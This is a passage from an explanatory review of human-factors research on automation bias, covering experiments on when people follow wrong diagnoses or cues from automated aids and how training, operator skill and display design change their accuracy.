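The difference probably arises because people who expect a diagnosis and get none know that they have to find the fault themselves. A wrong diagnosis gives no such signal, so people have to notice that the readings contradict it.

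Skitka's flight task showed the same ordering, but her aided group also lost a lot of accuracy when the aid failed to alert them. The aid was also silent when nothing was wrong, so people could take a missing alert to mean that all was well. Missing advice is less misleading when people already know there is a fault, because they can't take it to mean that nothing is wrong.

The 2015 experiment also avoids a weakness of earlier comparisons, in which people had more reason to expect one kind of failure than the other. But it measured accuracy only at the first failure, when people had seen nothing but correct advice. They might have been more accurate at the second failure.

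### Having seen the aid fail

Manzey and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, in which 88 new students used the same life-support system with the aid that carried out actions automatically. All of them knew that the aid could be wrong. For half, it gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

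Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail (20%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail (5%). Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference.

The early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. Students' trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, though it never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. Their checking did not decline as trust returned. Across the whole session, they looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify the diagnoses, compared with 92% for the other group.

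This experiment had no manual group. If people working by hand would again have been right 93% of the time, students who had not seen a failure were about 13 percentage points less accurate than manual workers when the aid was wrong, and those who had seen one were no less accurate. Given the gain of about nine points from the first experiment, seeing a failure would then lower the break-even reliability from about 60% to zero. This estimate is based on only 11 errors in total, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

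Still, seeing a failure is a promising remedy because the failure can happen in training, where it does no harm. Seeing one there raises b without making the aid less reliable at work.

#### Looking without noticing

Telling people to check the aid may be less effective, because many of those who followed the wrong diagnoses had already checked. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to detect the error. Only the students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading.

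In the second experiment, the simulation stopped as soon as students had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, and they had to report what they had seen. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had not checked everything. The other five had checked everything, but four of them could not recall the readings correctly. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low.

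This may help explain why the word "Verify" did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment. When prompted, people can look at an instrument without comparing it with the advice.

#### Experience of one failure may not help with another

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether the lesson from missed alarms also applies to wrong diagnoses. They trained 24 people with an aid that announced and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that the aid could fail.

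Participants who had experienced missed alarms later made fewer omission errors, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that 75% of participants in that study followed one. People apparently learned to distrust the alarm but not the diagnosis. Training should therefore include each kind of failure the aid is likely to produce.

### Skill at doing the task by hand

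An operator who does the task well without the aid should be better at noticing when the aid is wrong. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues tested this in simulated air traffic control (*Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, 2024). Participants first judged whether pairs of aircraft would reach a crossing point too close together. They then supervised automation that did some or all of the work of detecting and resolving conflicts, and had to step in when it failed.

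People who had done better at the manual task intervened faster and more accurately, but manual skill left much of the variation between people unexplained. Someone can be good at judging a conflict and still fail to look at the right pair of aircraft, so selecting supervisors by manual skill alone would probably include some who monitor poorly.

The study also does not show that training people in the manual task would make them better supervisors. Griffiths and colleagues measured existing differences in skill, and people who scored well may simply have been more attentive or motivated in both tasks.

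Skill raises b in the accounting rule, but it also raises m1 and m2. A highly skilled operator may therefore be the best person to supervise an aid yet gain the least from it. Suppose training raises manual accuracy from 80% to 90% and accuracy on the aid's failures from 50% to 60%, while accuracy when the aid is right stays at 95%. The loss on each failure is still 30 percentage points, but the gain on each success shrinks from 15 points to 5. The break-even reliability therefore rises from 67% to 86%, even though the trained operator does better both with and without the aid.

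Automation can also weaken the skills that people need when it fails. The students whose aid stabilized the life-support system for them did not get better at stabilizing it by hand, but they did get faster at diagnosing faults by hand. They had kept checking the aid's diagnoses, whereas the aid had carried out the actions for them. Laboratory studies lasting a few hours may understate such losses, which could build up over months or years of work.

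### How the aid presents its output

The way an aid shows the same information can change how tempting it is to follow. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) compared several cues in a visual search. Participants wore a headset that projected images onto their view of a real room. They studied a picture of one object for five seconds, then had to find it among 48 objects built from colored blocks.

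One cue was an arrow that always pointed toward an object. Another was an icon that kept a picture of the target in view without showing its location. A third marked the object's location on a small map, and when it was wrong, the results were much like those for the arrow.

The cues were always right for half of the 56 participants and wrong on 17% of trials (two out of 12 for each cue) for the other half. On those trials, the target was missing and the arrow pointed to an object that looked similar, so the correct response was to report that the target was not there.

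| Cue | Correct when the cue was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | 76% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% | 74% |
| None | – | – | 65% |

The overall figures for the two cues are calculated from the other columns. (The article also gives 57% for the icon when it was wrong, but that appears to be the error rate.)

The arrow raised *a* more than the icon did and lowered *b* much more. Both cues still improved overall accuracy because they were right five times as often as they were wrong. The arrow also saved about ten seconds per search, while people with the icon were slower than people with no cue.

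If a and b stayed the same at other reliabilities, the arrow would give higher accuracy than the icon above about 77% reliability and lower accuracy below it. If we assume manual accuracy is 65% on both kinds of trial, the arrow would match manual work at about 68% reliability and the icon at about 59%. The true break-even figures could be lower, because people without a cue may also find it hard to tell that a target is missing.

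People who followed a wrong arrow took about 11 seconds, while those who correctly rejected one took 41. To find out that the arrow was wrong, people had to search the room, which was the work the arrow was supposed to save them. The icon gave people less reason to skip that search and let them compare each object with the picture instead of relying on memory.

Warden and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment in which soldiers searched for enemy targets with the help of a cue that was 85% reliable. An arrow shown in a headset helped more than a cue on a handheld screen when it was right, but did more harm when it pointed to the wrong object.

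#### Graded alerts

An aid could also show how certain it is, so that people know when to check. Wickens and colleagues recommend this for decision aids, based on their 2015 experiment. Showing certainty should raise b without lowering a much, if the aid's certainty is a good guide to its errors.

Skitka's results give a rough idea of when an aid should show a warning instead of a direction. Aided students were right on 94% of events when the directions were right and 35% when they were wrong. If the message "uncertain" made students perform as well as the manual group, replacing a direction with that message would improve accuracy whenever the direction was more than about 16% likely to be wrong. If the aid showed no message, students would be right only 59% of the time, so withholding a direction would improve accuracy only if the direction was more than about 59% likely to be wrong. An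 aid should therefore indicate uncertainty instead of showing nothing.

Graded output has had mixed results. It gave a slight advantage in Swanson's search task and made drivers react faster, but it did not generally help Wickens and Colcombe's pilots, and people judging colored dots seemed to ignore it.

#### Showing the basis for the advice

Another approach is to let people see what the aid's advice would do. In the 2021 talk, Wickens describes two combined experiments with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An aid recommended how to resolve conflicts, but one time in six its advice sent an aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants also had a side view of the traffic that showed altitudes. The aid's first failure reduced success much less for them than for those who had only the usual view from above.

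However, the side view also gave people better raw data, which might have helped them resolve conflicts without the aid. A fair test of the aid would need a manual group with the same display.

Other tests of such displays have been less encouraging. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed wrong recommendations 61% of the time with a display that explained them and 51% of the time without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign of a benefit. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that showing what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual plant components, but not when it carried out whole procedures, where a person has more to follow.

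### The conditions compared

The table adds workload and false alarms from the earlier experiments.

| Condition | Usual effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automation does more of the work | Raises a, lowers b | Good for a; moderate for b, and disputed for expert crews |
| Aid gives wrong advice instead of none | Lowers b | Fairly good; two experiments with unaided groups agree |
| People have seen the same kind of failure | Raises b | Moderate; a controlled experiment, but with few errors |
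| People are skilled at the manual task | Raises b, m1 and m2 | Moderate for b; skill and intervention are correlated |
| Cue points directly to a location | Raises a, lowers b | Moderate; few trials with wrong cues |
| Aid shows how certain it is | May raise b | Weak; mixed results |
| Display shows the basis for the advice | May raise b | Weak; mixed results |
| Other tasks compete for attention | Lowers b, and can lower a | Good; several experiments |
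| Aid gives many false alarms | Can lower a, as people respond late or not at all | Moderate; strong effects in some tasks, none in others |
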